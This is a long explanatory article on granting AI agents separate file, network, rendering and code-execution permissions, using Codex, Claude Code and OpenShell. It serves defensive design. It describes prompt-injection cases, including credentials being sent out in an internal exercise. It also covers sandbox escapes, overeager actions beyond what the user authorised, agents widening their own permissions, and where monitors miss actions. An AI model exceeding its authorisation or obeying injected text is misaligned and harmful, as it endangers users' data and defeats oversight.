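# Separate permissions for file, network, rendering and code execution in AI applications

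## The four kinds of access and why they are granted separately

An AI application is a program that uses a language model to do tasks for someone. The first chat programs only returned text. Current applications also open and change files, fetch pages from the internet, show charts and web pages inside the conversation, and run programs that the model wrote. Each of these requires a different kind of access: file access, network access, rendering (displaying output) and code execution.

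A permission is a rule that lets a program perform a kind of action on a stated set of resources, such as reading a particular folder or contacting a particular server. Its scope is the resources, actions and period it covers. A developer can control all four kinds of access with a single setting, or grant each separately with its own scope. Granting them separately makes sense because each does different damage when something goes wrong, and hardly any task needs all four with the broadest scope.

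### Where each kind of access arises

The model in an AI application has no access to anything itself; it only takes in text and returns text. Everything else happens in the harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness performs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The model issued a tool call and a harness with the necessary permission carried it out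 when people complain that "the model deleted my files".

An AI application gets file access through the tools that read, search and edit documents. It gets network access through the tools that fetch web pages and through connectors to outside services, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. Code execution happens in the execution environment, where commands and model-written programs run. This environment may be the user's own computer, a container on a server (a group of processes walled off from the rest) or a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer).

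Rendering is the last step, in which the browser or chat window displays the reply. Plain text does nothing when displayed, but a reply that arrives as a web page can be active content, which is displayed output that makes the viewer's software do something, such as load an image from a distant server, follow a link or run a script. The viewer's browser performs these actions, so limits on the harness or the execution environment do not restrict it. Rendering therefore needs separate limits, which browsers already have. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) mentions several, including the content security policy, a set of rules in the browser that controls where a page may load content from and where it may connect.

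A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. It may cover only part of an application, so it is useful to know which parts run inside it. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Probability and damage

An application's risk depends on the probability *p* that it fails and the damage *d* that a failure does. In the crudest form, expected loss is *p* × *d*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, splits risk the same way and reports that training and safeguards have lowered the probability of failure, while every new kind of access raises the possible damage. The company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have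 refused to do a year earlier.

The upper limit on *d* is the blast radius: everything that a component could read, change, send out or destroy if it acted against its owner. Permissions work mainly on this quantity. A model confined to one folder is about as likely to misread its instructions as a model with the run of the disk, but it misreads them inside one folder. (The separation is not perfect. An application that can reach two websites meets less hostile text than one that can reach all of them, so a narrow scope lowers *p* a little as well.)

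Reducing *p* alone is not enough, because the model is probabilistic and attackers choose their inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a gatekeeper that correctly refuses forbidden access 99 per cent of the time. That might be adequate against accidents, but an attacker can use automated methods to search for the remaining one per cent. Anthropic similarly distinguishes training, instructions and filters, which shape what the model tends to do, from limits on the environment, which determine what it is able to do.

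Anthropic describes three sources of failure. The user may misuse the application, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by ordering a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Better models make fewer such mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, and Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task. Outside attackers may target the surrounding software by conventional means, or the model through what it reads. A limit on access applies in all three cases. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can send it out from there.

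### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack specific to these systems, in which text that reaches a model makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream of text. If a model is asked to summarise a web page and the page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it.

The malicious text usually arrives inside something the application fetched or opened. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the primary threat to coding agents, which take in code repositories, project histories and tool responses that strangers can write to. Vetting the tool does not help much, because a sound tool will still deliver a document that contains malicious text.

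Forbidding models to take instructions from what they read would break them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is also outside text that changes a model's behaviour, and that the model could not learn to use the tool without it. They compare this to software that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do this with nearly every page, and they stay tolerably safe because they track which address each script came from and can confine it accordingly. An AI application can identify the source of an instruction much less reliably, and any confinement it applies to the instruction itself is probabilistic at best.

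Anthropic reports that single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1 per cent of the time on a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. The rate rises to around 5 to 6 per cent when the attacker can adapt over a hundred attempts. These are good results, but Anthropic is reporting on its own model, and a 0.1 per cent rate across ten thousand exposed sessions would still mean about ten successful attacks.

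Anthropic reports a much worse result from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. This is direct injection, in which the attacker's words arrive through the user, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Claude Code had too much access because it could both read the credentials folder and connect freely to the internet. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case, making the folder unreadable and blocking the outgoing connection whatever the model intends.

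### Older forms of the same idea

The reasons for separating permissions predate AI. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the principle of least privilege its standard wording, that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They add that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

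A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone who is wrongly refused access cannot do their work and complains. When a rule meant to forbid access is faulty, nothing visible happens, and the gap can stay open for years. The most common form of this principle is an allowlist, a list of permitted items with everything else refused.

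Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI application than to the programs of 1975. The developer of a phone app knows what it is for and can fix its permissions in advance, but an AI application's purpose depends on what the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to comment on one issue in a project tracker. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions, but the model's input already contains text from strangers. Nobody has a settled method for deriving the new set safely. Separate permissions for four kinds of access are a coarse substitute, but a developer can specify them before the user types anything.

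Older work also examines whose authority a program is using. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it the right to write files there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to state whose authority it is using at a given moment. He also notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody widened its permissions.

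Hardy's remedy was the capability, a term that Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. This meaning is unrelated to the skills of an AI model. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different mechanisms.

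A model with tools is almost inherently a confused deputy, because it acts with the user's authority on text that may come from anyone. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* quotes Microsoft's security architecture for MCP on Windows, which describes injection in these terms. Capabilities help here, though less than they helped the compiler. An injected instruction cannot create a capability that the application lacks, but it can still cause the model to misuse one that the application holds.

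The operating system OpenBSD is an early working example of permissions divided by kind. A program calls the function pledge to declare which groups of system functions it will need from then on, and the system blocks the rest. OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page lists about three dozen groups, with separate entries for reading files, writing them, creating them, using the network, looking up internet addresses and starting other programs. A program can give up more groups later but can never get one back, and in most cases the system kills a program that tries a forbidden operation. A second function, unveil, restricts which parts of the file system a program can reach. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the first call hides the whole file system except for one stated path, and the program then adds others, each with its own rights to read, write, execute or create. A scope has to state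 which actions are allowed and on what, and the two functions together cover both.

Execution is hard to restrict with either function. A program started by a restricted program doesn't inherit its unveil limits, and it has pledge limits only if the developer has arranged to pass them on. Permission to start other programs can therefore undo limits on file and network access, which is a first example of how permissions interact. Both functions also depend on a developer who has studied what the program needs. According to the unveil page, hiding parts of the file system from arbitrary programs is dangerous. A script that a model has just written is such an arbitrary program, so its limits have to be set from outside the script.

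### The case to avoid

The simplest design runs the application with the user's own rights instead of granting each kind of access separately. NVIDIA describes coding agents as running command-line tools this way. This is convenient, and no action fails because the application lacks a permission the user has.

Giving an AI application all of its user's rights exposes more to damage than any other choice short of giving it an administrator's account. Those rights cover everything the person has needed over the years, including old projects, saved logins, tax records and shared drives, while a single task needs only a small part of them. People can hold such broad rights because they mostly know whose wishes they are carrying out, but a model under prompt injection mistakes an attacker's wishes for its user's. The rights also come as a bundle, so an application that only needs to read a folder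 can also write to it, run programs and contact any server.

Code can also inherit access inside an application. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same container as the access tokens for other services. A prompt injection could expose the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have helped, but the engineers distrusted that fix because it relied on a guess about what a capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, they moved the tokens out of the code's reach. A separate proxy now fetches them from a vault and calls the outside services.

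One exception is a disposable container that holds nothing of value, where full rights do little harm. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. But even an agent that acts as an extension of its user can work with only a small part of the user's rights.

### An invented example: the report assistant

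The rest of the discussion uses one hypothetical application. An analyst writes a monthly report with an assistant that works in a folder of 400 files. Twelve files hold customers' personal data, one holds an API key (a secret string that lets any program that has it use a paid service in the analyst's name), and the other 387 are ordinary notes and spreadsheets. The assistant fetches figures from two public sites, runs Python code to draw charts, and shows the finished report as a web page inside a chat window. Somebody left the personal data and the key in the folder, but the report needs neither.

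| Kind of access | What the report needs | What the analyst's full rights would allow |
|---|---|---|
| File | Read the 387 ordinary files; write to one output folder | Read, change or delete all 400 files and everything else in the analyst's account |
| Network | Fetch figures from two sites | Contact any server that the analyst's computer can reach |
| Rendering | Show text, tables and the assistant's own charts | Load outside images, follow links and run scripts in the chat window |
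| Code execution | Run Python on the fetched figures and selected files | Start any program that the analyst can start, with the analyst's saved logins |

Suppose one of the two public sites contains an injected instruction and the model follows it, which is equally likely under either set of permissions. With the permissions in the middle column, the assistant could put false figures into the report, corrupt the files in its output folder or misuse what it read in the ordinary files. With those in the right column, it could also reach the customers' data, the key and the rest of the analyst's account.

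## How permissions are written down and enforced

The permissions that the report assistant needs fit into one column of a table, but a table written in English doesn't enforce them. Someone has to write them as data that a program can read, and software has to check each action against that data and refuse any that isn't allowed. This can fail in two ways: a rule may mean something its author did not intend, or an action may bypass the software that applies the rule.

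### A policy as data

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta feature of Codex. A profile is a named policy with two tables of rules, one for files and one for the network. Each entry in the file table pairs a path with one of three values. `read` lets commands read files and list folders, `write` also allows creating, changing, renaming and deleting, and `deny` forbids both reading and writing. This is coarser than OpenBSD's unveil, which has a separate right for creating files. A Codex command allowed to add a file to a folder is also allowed to delete everything else there.

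Each entry in the network table pairs a domain pattern with `allow` or `deny`. There is no table for rendering or code execution. A profile applies to the commands that Codex runs on the user's computer, so it limits what running code can reach but not how a chat window displays the result.

Codex comes with three built-in profiles. `:read-only` stops commands from changing anything, `:workspace` lets them write inside the workspace and the system's temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the restrictions. A new profile can inherit from either of the first two, or from another named profile, and define only what differs. Codex rejects `:danger-full-access` as a parent.

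OpenAI recommends inheritance because a new profile keeps the protections of the one it extends. For example, a profile that extends `:workspace` keeps the `.codex` folder, which holds the agent's own settings, read-only. But a profile also inherits grants of access. OpenAI's example of a profile confined to the workspace extends `:workspace` and then adds a rule denying access to the disk's root. That rule would be pointless unless `:workspace` left the rest of the disk readable, so a profile that extends `:workspace` without adding the rule apparently lets the agent read files outside the workspace, such as tax records.

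When several file entries cover the same path, the most specific one applies. If two are equally specific, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. A profile can therefore deny access to the Documents folder but make one of its subfolders writable. For domains, `deny` always overrides `allow`, so if a profile denies a domain and all its subdomains, a narrower entry can't allow one of them.

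Other products settle such conflicts differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow permission cannot reopen a denied area. Its sandbox has separate settings, however, and these can re-allow a path inside a denied area, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. An administrator who copies a policy line by line from one tool to another, or even between two layers of the same tool, may end up with a different policy.

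### Six requests under one profile

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample profile called "project-edit". It lists two workspace roots, `~/code/app` and `~/code/shared-lib`, and its file rules apply to both of them and to the current session's working folder.

| Table | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| File | System paths that common tools need in order to run | `read` |
| File | Everything under a workspace root | `write` |
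| File | The `.devcontainer` folder under a root | `read` |
| File | Any file under a root whose name ends in `.env` | `deny` |
| Network | `api.openai.com` | `allow` |
| Network | `objects.githubusercontent.com` | `allow` |
| Network | `*.github.com` | `allow` |
| Network | `tracking.example.com` | `deny` |

Files ending in `.env` usually hold passwords and keys. The `.devcontainer` folder describes the environment a project runs in. Suppose commands under this profile make six requests.

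1. *Change `~/code/app/src/main.py`.* Only the entry for the workspace root matches, and its value is `write`. Codex allows the change.
2. *Change a file in `~/code/app/.devcontainer`.* The root entry says `write` and the folder's own entry says `read`. The folder's entry is more specific, so Codex refuses the change, though it would let the command read the file.
3. *Read `~/code/shared-lib/test/local.env`.* The root entry would allow this, since `write` includes reading. The narrower `.env` entry denies it, and Codex refuses.
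4. *Read `~/Documents/taxes.pdf`.* No entry covers this file. This version of the profile inherits nothing, and Codex keeps file access restricted where no rule opens it, so it refuses.
5. *Connect to `api.github.com`.* The pattern `*.github.com` covers subdomains, and Codex allows the connection.
6. *Connect to `github.com`.* The same pattern does not cover the bare domain, and no other entry allows it. Codex refuses.

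The last decision will surprise people, because most would read `*.github.com` as all of GitHub. In Codex's notation, `**.github.com` covers the domain and its subdomains, and `github.com` covers only the domain. The mistake errs on the side of safety because it blocks access the developer meant to allow. A developer whose download fails will notice and correct the pattern, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected of systems that refuse by default.

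The entry for `tracking.example.com` has no effect now, because the profile would refuse that domain anyway. It would take effect if someone later added `*`, which allows every public domain.

The `.env` rule has a weakness on Linux and Windows, where Codex may have to search for matching files before it starts the sandbox. Whoever writes the profile can limit how many folder levels Codex searches, and a secret below that limit presumably stays readable. They can raise the limit, which slows startup, or move the secrets out of the workspace.

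### Network access with no domains listed

A profile can also turn on network access without listing any domains. OpenAI's documentation, in a copy from July 2026, gives conflicting accounts of what happens then. According to its reference table, Codex blocks all requests to domains if no entry allows one. According to the explanatory text further down, Codex uses "full network behavior by default" once network access is on, which would let all requests through. OpenAI advises most users to add domain rules as well.

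OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests how both could be true. It covers Codex's older sandbox settings, in which network access and the proxy (a relay that filters outgoing traffic) have separate switches. When the network is on, commands can connect anywhere if the proxy is off, but can't reach any external server if the proxy is on and no domains are listed. If profiles work the same way, the answer depends on whether the proxy is running, and according to the reference table for profiles, turning on network access does not start the proxy by itself. But OpenAI does not apply this explanation to profiles, so it remains an inference. OpenAI's sample profile for public web access explicitly allows `*`, which slightly favours the stricter reading.

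Neither reading is safe to rely on. A profile can instead explicitly turn the network off or list the domains it needs. Codex also has a command that runs a program under a chosen profile, so an administrator can quickly check whether a connection succeeds.

If the old sandbox setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, or the user gives it on the command line, Codex applies the old settings and ignores the default profile. A line left over in another file can therefore stop a profile from taking effect. If an organisation centrally restricts which profiles are available, Codex uses profiles anyway, but OpenAI still tells administrators to remove the old settings first.

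### Rules that can change during a run

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, fixes some permissions for the whole run and lets an operator change others. In the spring of 2026 NVIDIA divided its policies into four domains:

| Domain | What it controls | When an operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Which paths the agent can read and write | Only when creating the sandbox |
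| Process | Attempts to gain higher privileges, and dangerous requests to the operating system | Only when creating the sandbox |
| Network | Which outgoing connections the agent can make | While the agent runs |
| Inference | Which servers receive the agent's calls to a language model | While the agent runs |

NVIDIA's overview gives no reason for the split, but the underlying mechanisms suggest one. OpenShell uses two Linux kernel features, Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict requests to the operating system. A process takes on these restrictions when it starts, passes them to every process it starts, and cannot lift them. OpenBSD's pledge also lets a program add restrictions but not remove them, because otherwise an attacker who took over the program could remove them too. Network connections and model calls, by contrast, can pass through a component outside the sandbox.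 That component can read a new list before the next connection without changing the running process.

The split also suits the work because a developer can usually say in advance which folders a task involves, but an agent often discovers halfway through that it needs a package from another server. If each new server required restarting the sandbox, people would be tempted to allow every server at the start. However, network permissions may change after someone has reviewed them, so a useful record has to include each change.

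In its current documentation, for version 0.1.7, NVIDIA lists provider credentials instead of inference as the fourth domain. The agent holds only a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real credential when the agent contacts an endpoint the policy authorises. This resembles the vault that Anthropic's engineers built to keep tokens away from model-written code. Operators can replace or revoke a credential during a run, but only newly started processes receive a new environment variable.

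### Checks before the model runs

Software can apply some rules before it calls the model. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes assigning each agent a permission tier that limits which tools it may have. The tier is recorded in the agent's definition, the file that also contains its instructions and list of tools. Software checks the definition before anyone can use it, so a violation causes an error then instead of a refusal in the middle of a task. As a hypothetical example, a reviewing agent in a read-only tier would fail the check if its definition also listed a tool for running commands.

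Madatha adds a list of forbidden commands and paths. The harness checks this list through hooks, which are small programs that run before a tool call. All of this is ordinary code with fixed outcomes. Madatha argues that an unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another one, so a second model cannot serve as the guard. The mechanisms worked as specified in small tests with deliberate violations. Nobody has yet tested whether they help developers in practice.

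Madatha also surveyed 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public code repositories and found that fewer than 1 per cent declared any permission boundaries. The share was 33 per cent for automation scripts in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code. Madatha calls the comparison indicative only, since it rests on a fragile parser and 31 confirmed cases. The survey covered instruction files and agent definitions, but Codex and Claude Code keep most of their permission settings in other files, often outside the repository. The figure therefore suggests that people rarely write permissions next to the instructions they give an agent, but it doesn't measure how many agents run without limits.

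### The harness and the operating system

A tier can block an agent from using a tool, but it doesn't control what a permitted tool does while it runs. The harness and the operating system each apply a further check then.

Suppose the report assistant's model makes a tool call to run a chart script with Python. The harness checks the program and script names against a rule that allows Python, then starts the program. The script then opens a file of customer data and starts a second program, which contacts a server. The harness doesn't check these later steps because the model didn't request them through a tool call. NVIDIA warns that attackers deliberately use approved tools to reach restricted ones. Having the harness read the script beforehand would help only a little, because a script can load more code or assemble its commands while it runs.

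The operating system is better placed to enforce permissions because every process must go through it to open a file, start a program or make a connection. It can attach the sandbox's rules to the first process and pass them on to every child process. Anthropic explains that the limit then holds for any command the model runs, even one that does more than its name suggests. In the example, the operating system would block access to both the customer file and the unlisted server.

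Operating system controls also have a limit, because they apply to files and connections and not to the meaning of a request. If the assistant uses an MCP tool to delete a calendar entry, the deletion happens on another company's server, and the user's operating system handles at most an encrypted connection to an address the policy allows. The harness has access to the tool's name and arguments, so it can distinguish deleting from reading. For actions of this kind, the harness's check on the call is the only one available on the user's side.

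An application that can run code and use outside services needs both permission rules and a sandbox, but it may not have both by default. According to course slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, which leaves the permission rules as the only layer of protection.

Codex lets administrators forbid the reading of certain files throughout an organisation. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, on native Windows this rule covers Codex's own file tools but not reads by shell commands. A program started from the shell can therefore still read a forbidden file, even though the rule is the same as on other systems.

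### When the software cannot enforce a policy

If a sandbox fails to start, or the operating system does not support a particular rule, the application can either block the command or run it without protection. Codex blocks it, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

By default, Claude Code instead shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported. Anthropic provides a setting that makes it refuse to start in these cases, intended for organisations that require the sandbox for security. The default lets new users start the program even when the sandbox is unavailable, but anyone who misses the warning will wrongly assume that commands are sandboxed.

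How often this matters depends on the operating system:

| System | Codex | Claude Code's command sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Uses the system's built-in sandbox; refuses policies that it cannot enforce | Uses the same built-in sandbox; nothing to install |
| Linux | Full strength depends on kernel features that some container hosts block; refuses some detailed policies there | Needs two additional packages; without them, warns and runs unprotected by default |
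| Native Windows | Strongest in an "elevated" mode with separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules; the fallback mode isolates the network less well and refuses some policies | Not available; users can run it inside Windows' Linux subsystem |

A company with all three systems therefore cannot assume that one profile will give the same protection on each. A profile that makes a folder writable and one file inside it unreadable may work on a Mac, while the fallback mode on Windows refuses to run anything under that profile. Such refusals are irritating and create pressure to loosen the profile for everybody.

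Codex enforces an organisation's rules less strictly than its own sandbox. Business customers can have it fetch those rules from OpenAI's servers. In the version that OpenAI documented in June 2026, Codex continues without the rules if it has no valid stored copy and cannot fetch a new one. A network fault can therefore remove restrictions that an administrator believes are mandatory. Organisations can avoid this dependence on the connection by installing the rules through a file on the computer or device-management software.

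### What a profile does not govern

Even when fully enforced, a Codex profile covers only part of the application. Like the Codex sandbox, as Bolin described it, a profile does not cover tools from MCP servers. OpenAI lists connectors to other apps, browser and desktop control, and its cloud service as other parts with their own controls. The profile also does not restrict commands that a user approves to run outside the sandbox.

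Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's permission rules govern the built-in tools for reading and editing files, and when Claude operates the screen, it uses the user's real desktop. Claude Code merges the file paths in the permission rules with those in the sandbox's rules, so a rule that forbids the Read tool to open a file also stops a sandboxed command from reading it. Sandboxed commands still inherit the harness's environment variables, including any passwords stored there, unless the user has configured Claude Code to remove them.

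NVIDIA finds that in many products, hooks, scripts packaged as "skills", and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights. It recommends sandboxing the entire development program and everything it starts, not just its command-line tool.

Storing a policy in a file creates another risk, because an agent that can edit the file can widen its own permissions. Claude Code's sandbox automatically blocks commands from writing to its settings files. NVIDIA recommends protecting all of an agent's configuration files, including those inside the workspace. Under its recommendation, users could not approve an exception in the application and would have to edit the file by hand.

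### Policies set by an organisation

Users can loosen their own settings, so organisations want some rules that users cannot change. OpenAI distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change, but only until Codex next starts. Administrators can also publish a list of permitted profiles, and Codex then refuses all others, including any built-in profiles OpenAI adds later. Command rules set as requirements can forbid a command or require approval for it, but cannot allow one. If they conflict with a user's rules, Codex applies the stricter decision.

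Rules that combine across levels are riskier. In Claude Code, the organisation's value for a simple on-off setting replaces the user's, but lists from all levels merge, so a developer can add readable folders to the organisation's list. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code use only the organisation's list of readable folders, and a similar one for domains. There is no such setting for the list of commands exempt from the sandbox, so a developer can always add to that list.

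OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in read-only or workspace mode. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

In January 2026 NVIDIA's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a similar scheme in four tiers:

1. The organisation denies access to critical files outside the workspace. Neither a user's allowlist nor a user's approval can override this.
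2. The agent may read and write inside its workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. An allowlist permits specific further operations that a function needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. The system refuses everything else by default, and the user can approve exceptions case by case.

The first tier has to be a requirement above the Codex profile, because a more specific path in the profile could allow access that another entry there denies. Administrators also have to write the requirement so that it doesn't block what the third tier permits. NVIDIA's example of a permitted key is in the folder where developers keep their login keys, so an organisation that denies the whole folder also denies that key unless its own rule makes an exception.

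The second tier is the weak point for the report assistant. It would keep the assistant away from the analyst's tax records and saved logins, but the twelve files of customer data and the file holding the API key are inside the workspace, where the assistant may read and write without asking. The analyst would have to move those thirteen files elsewhere or add a `deny` entry for each.

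## Who approves access, and how well approval works

A policy that blocks everything it doesn't list will eventually block something a task needs. The user, an administrator or a second model then has to decide whether to allow it. The decision may cover a single command or every similar command from then on.

### Five ways to grant access

| Way of granting | What the decision covers | How long the grant lasts |
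|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | One command, edit or connection | That action, or in some products the rest of the session |
| Standing rule | A pattern, such as every command that begins with certain words | Until someone removes the rule |
| Grant for one task | The resources and actions that one request needs | Until the task ends, if the software withdraws it |
| Administrator's decision | What users may do and which grants they may make | Until the administrator changes it |
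| Automated reviewer | One action, judged against a written policy and the user's request | That action |

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic considers this workable only because most of the product's users are developers, who can read a shell command and judge what it would do. Most users of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop assistant for general office work, can't do this, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach little beyond the folder the user has chosen. Anthropic advises administrators to set a boundary with no exceptions where typical users lack the expertise to evaluate one.

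Codex users can choose when Codex asks for approval. According to OpenAI, the "on-request" policy makes Codex ask when an action needs to leave the sandbox, and "untrusted" makes it ask before any command except known-safe read commands. "Never" turns off prompts but leaves the sandbox on, so Codex can do only what the sandbox allows. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, adds that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

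Standing rules remove the prompt for a whole pattern of commands. OpenAI's staff have rules that let Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub or inspect a server cluster without asking, and these rules cover only commands that read. Many users write much broader ones. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, because a Python script can start any other program. (Anthropic's wording leaves open whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule.)

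*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

### What approval rates show

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and says it noticed the problem within weeks of the launch. It also says users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them but only 3 per cent of permission requests. This shows that users don't accept everything, though people have many reasons to reject a safe plan.

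The approval rate cannot show how many approvals were mistaken. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 in 100. A high rate can also occur without fatigue, since Codex's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. To count mistakes, Anthropic would need to know which approved commands the user would have refused after reading them properly, and a log of clicks doesn't include that information.

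One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent in internal use, because commands that stayed within its limits no longer needed approval. This figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts any more carefully.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, but the counts fit overconfidence equally well. Interrupting can also come too late. A user can stop the agent after a bad edit and undo it, but can't undo some other actions, such as sending a file to a stranger.

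### A test with planted commands

To measure how often people mistakenly approve dangerous commands, Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

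Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. But fatigue can explain only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about five in six. Presumably they weren't reading the prompts or couldn't tell what the commands would do.

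Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110. Testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught, but only about 5 per cent of those it missed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a prepared environment where nothing of their own was at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it compared auto mode with typical users, not careful reviewers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

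Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been working on riskier systems.

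### Claude Code auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this mode approves actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, as do commands that a narrow user rule allows. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can check them later through version control. All other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. Auto mode suspends the user's broad rules, because a rule allowing every Python script, for example, would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

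The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of tools. Claude's explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If Claude proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the name or made it up.

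A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. One set contains "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Blocked among 10,000 real actions, counted as harmless | Missed among 52 real overeager actions | Missed among 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
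|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

At a miss rate of 17 per cent, auto mode catches 83 per cent of overeager actions. If Claude attempts five such actions and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching all five is 0.83⁵, or about 39 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 61 per cent. This estimate is rough because the miss rate is based on 52 cases. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, which would put the chance that at least one of the five gets through between about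 38 and 83 per cent.

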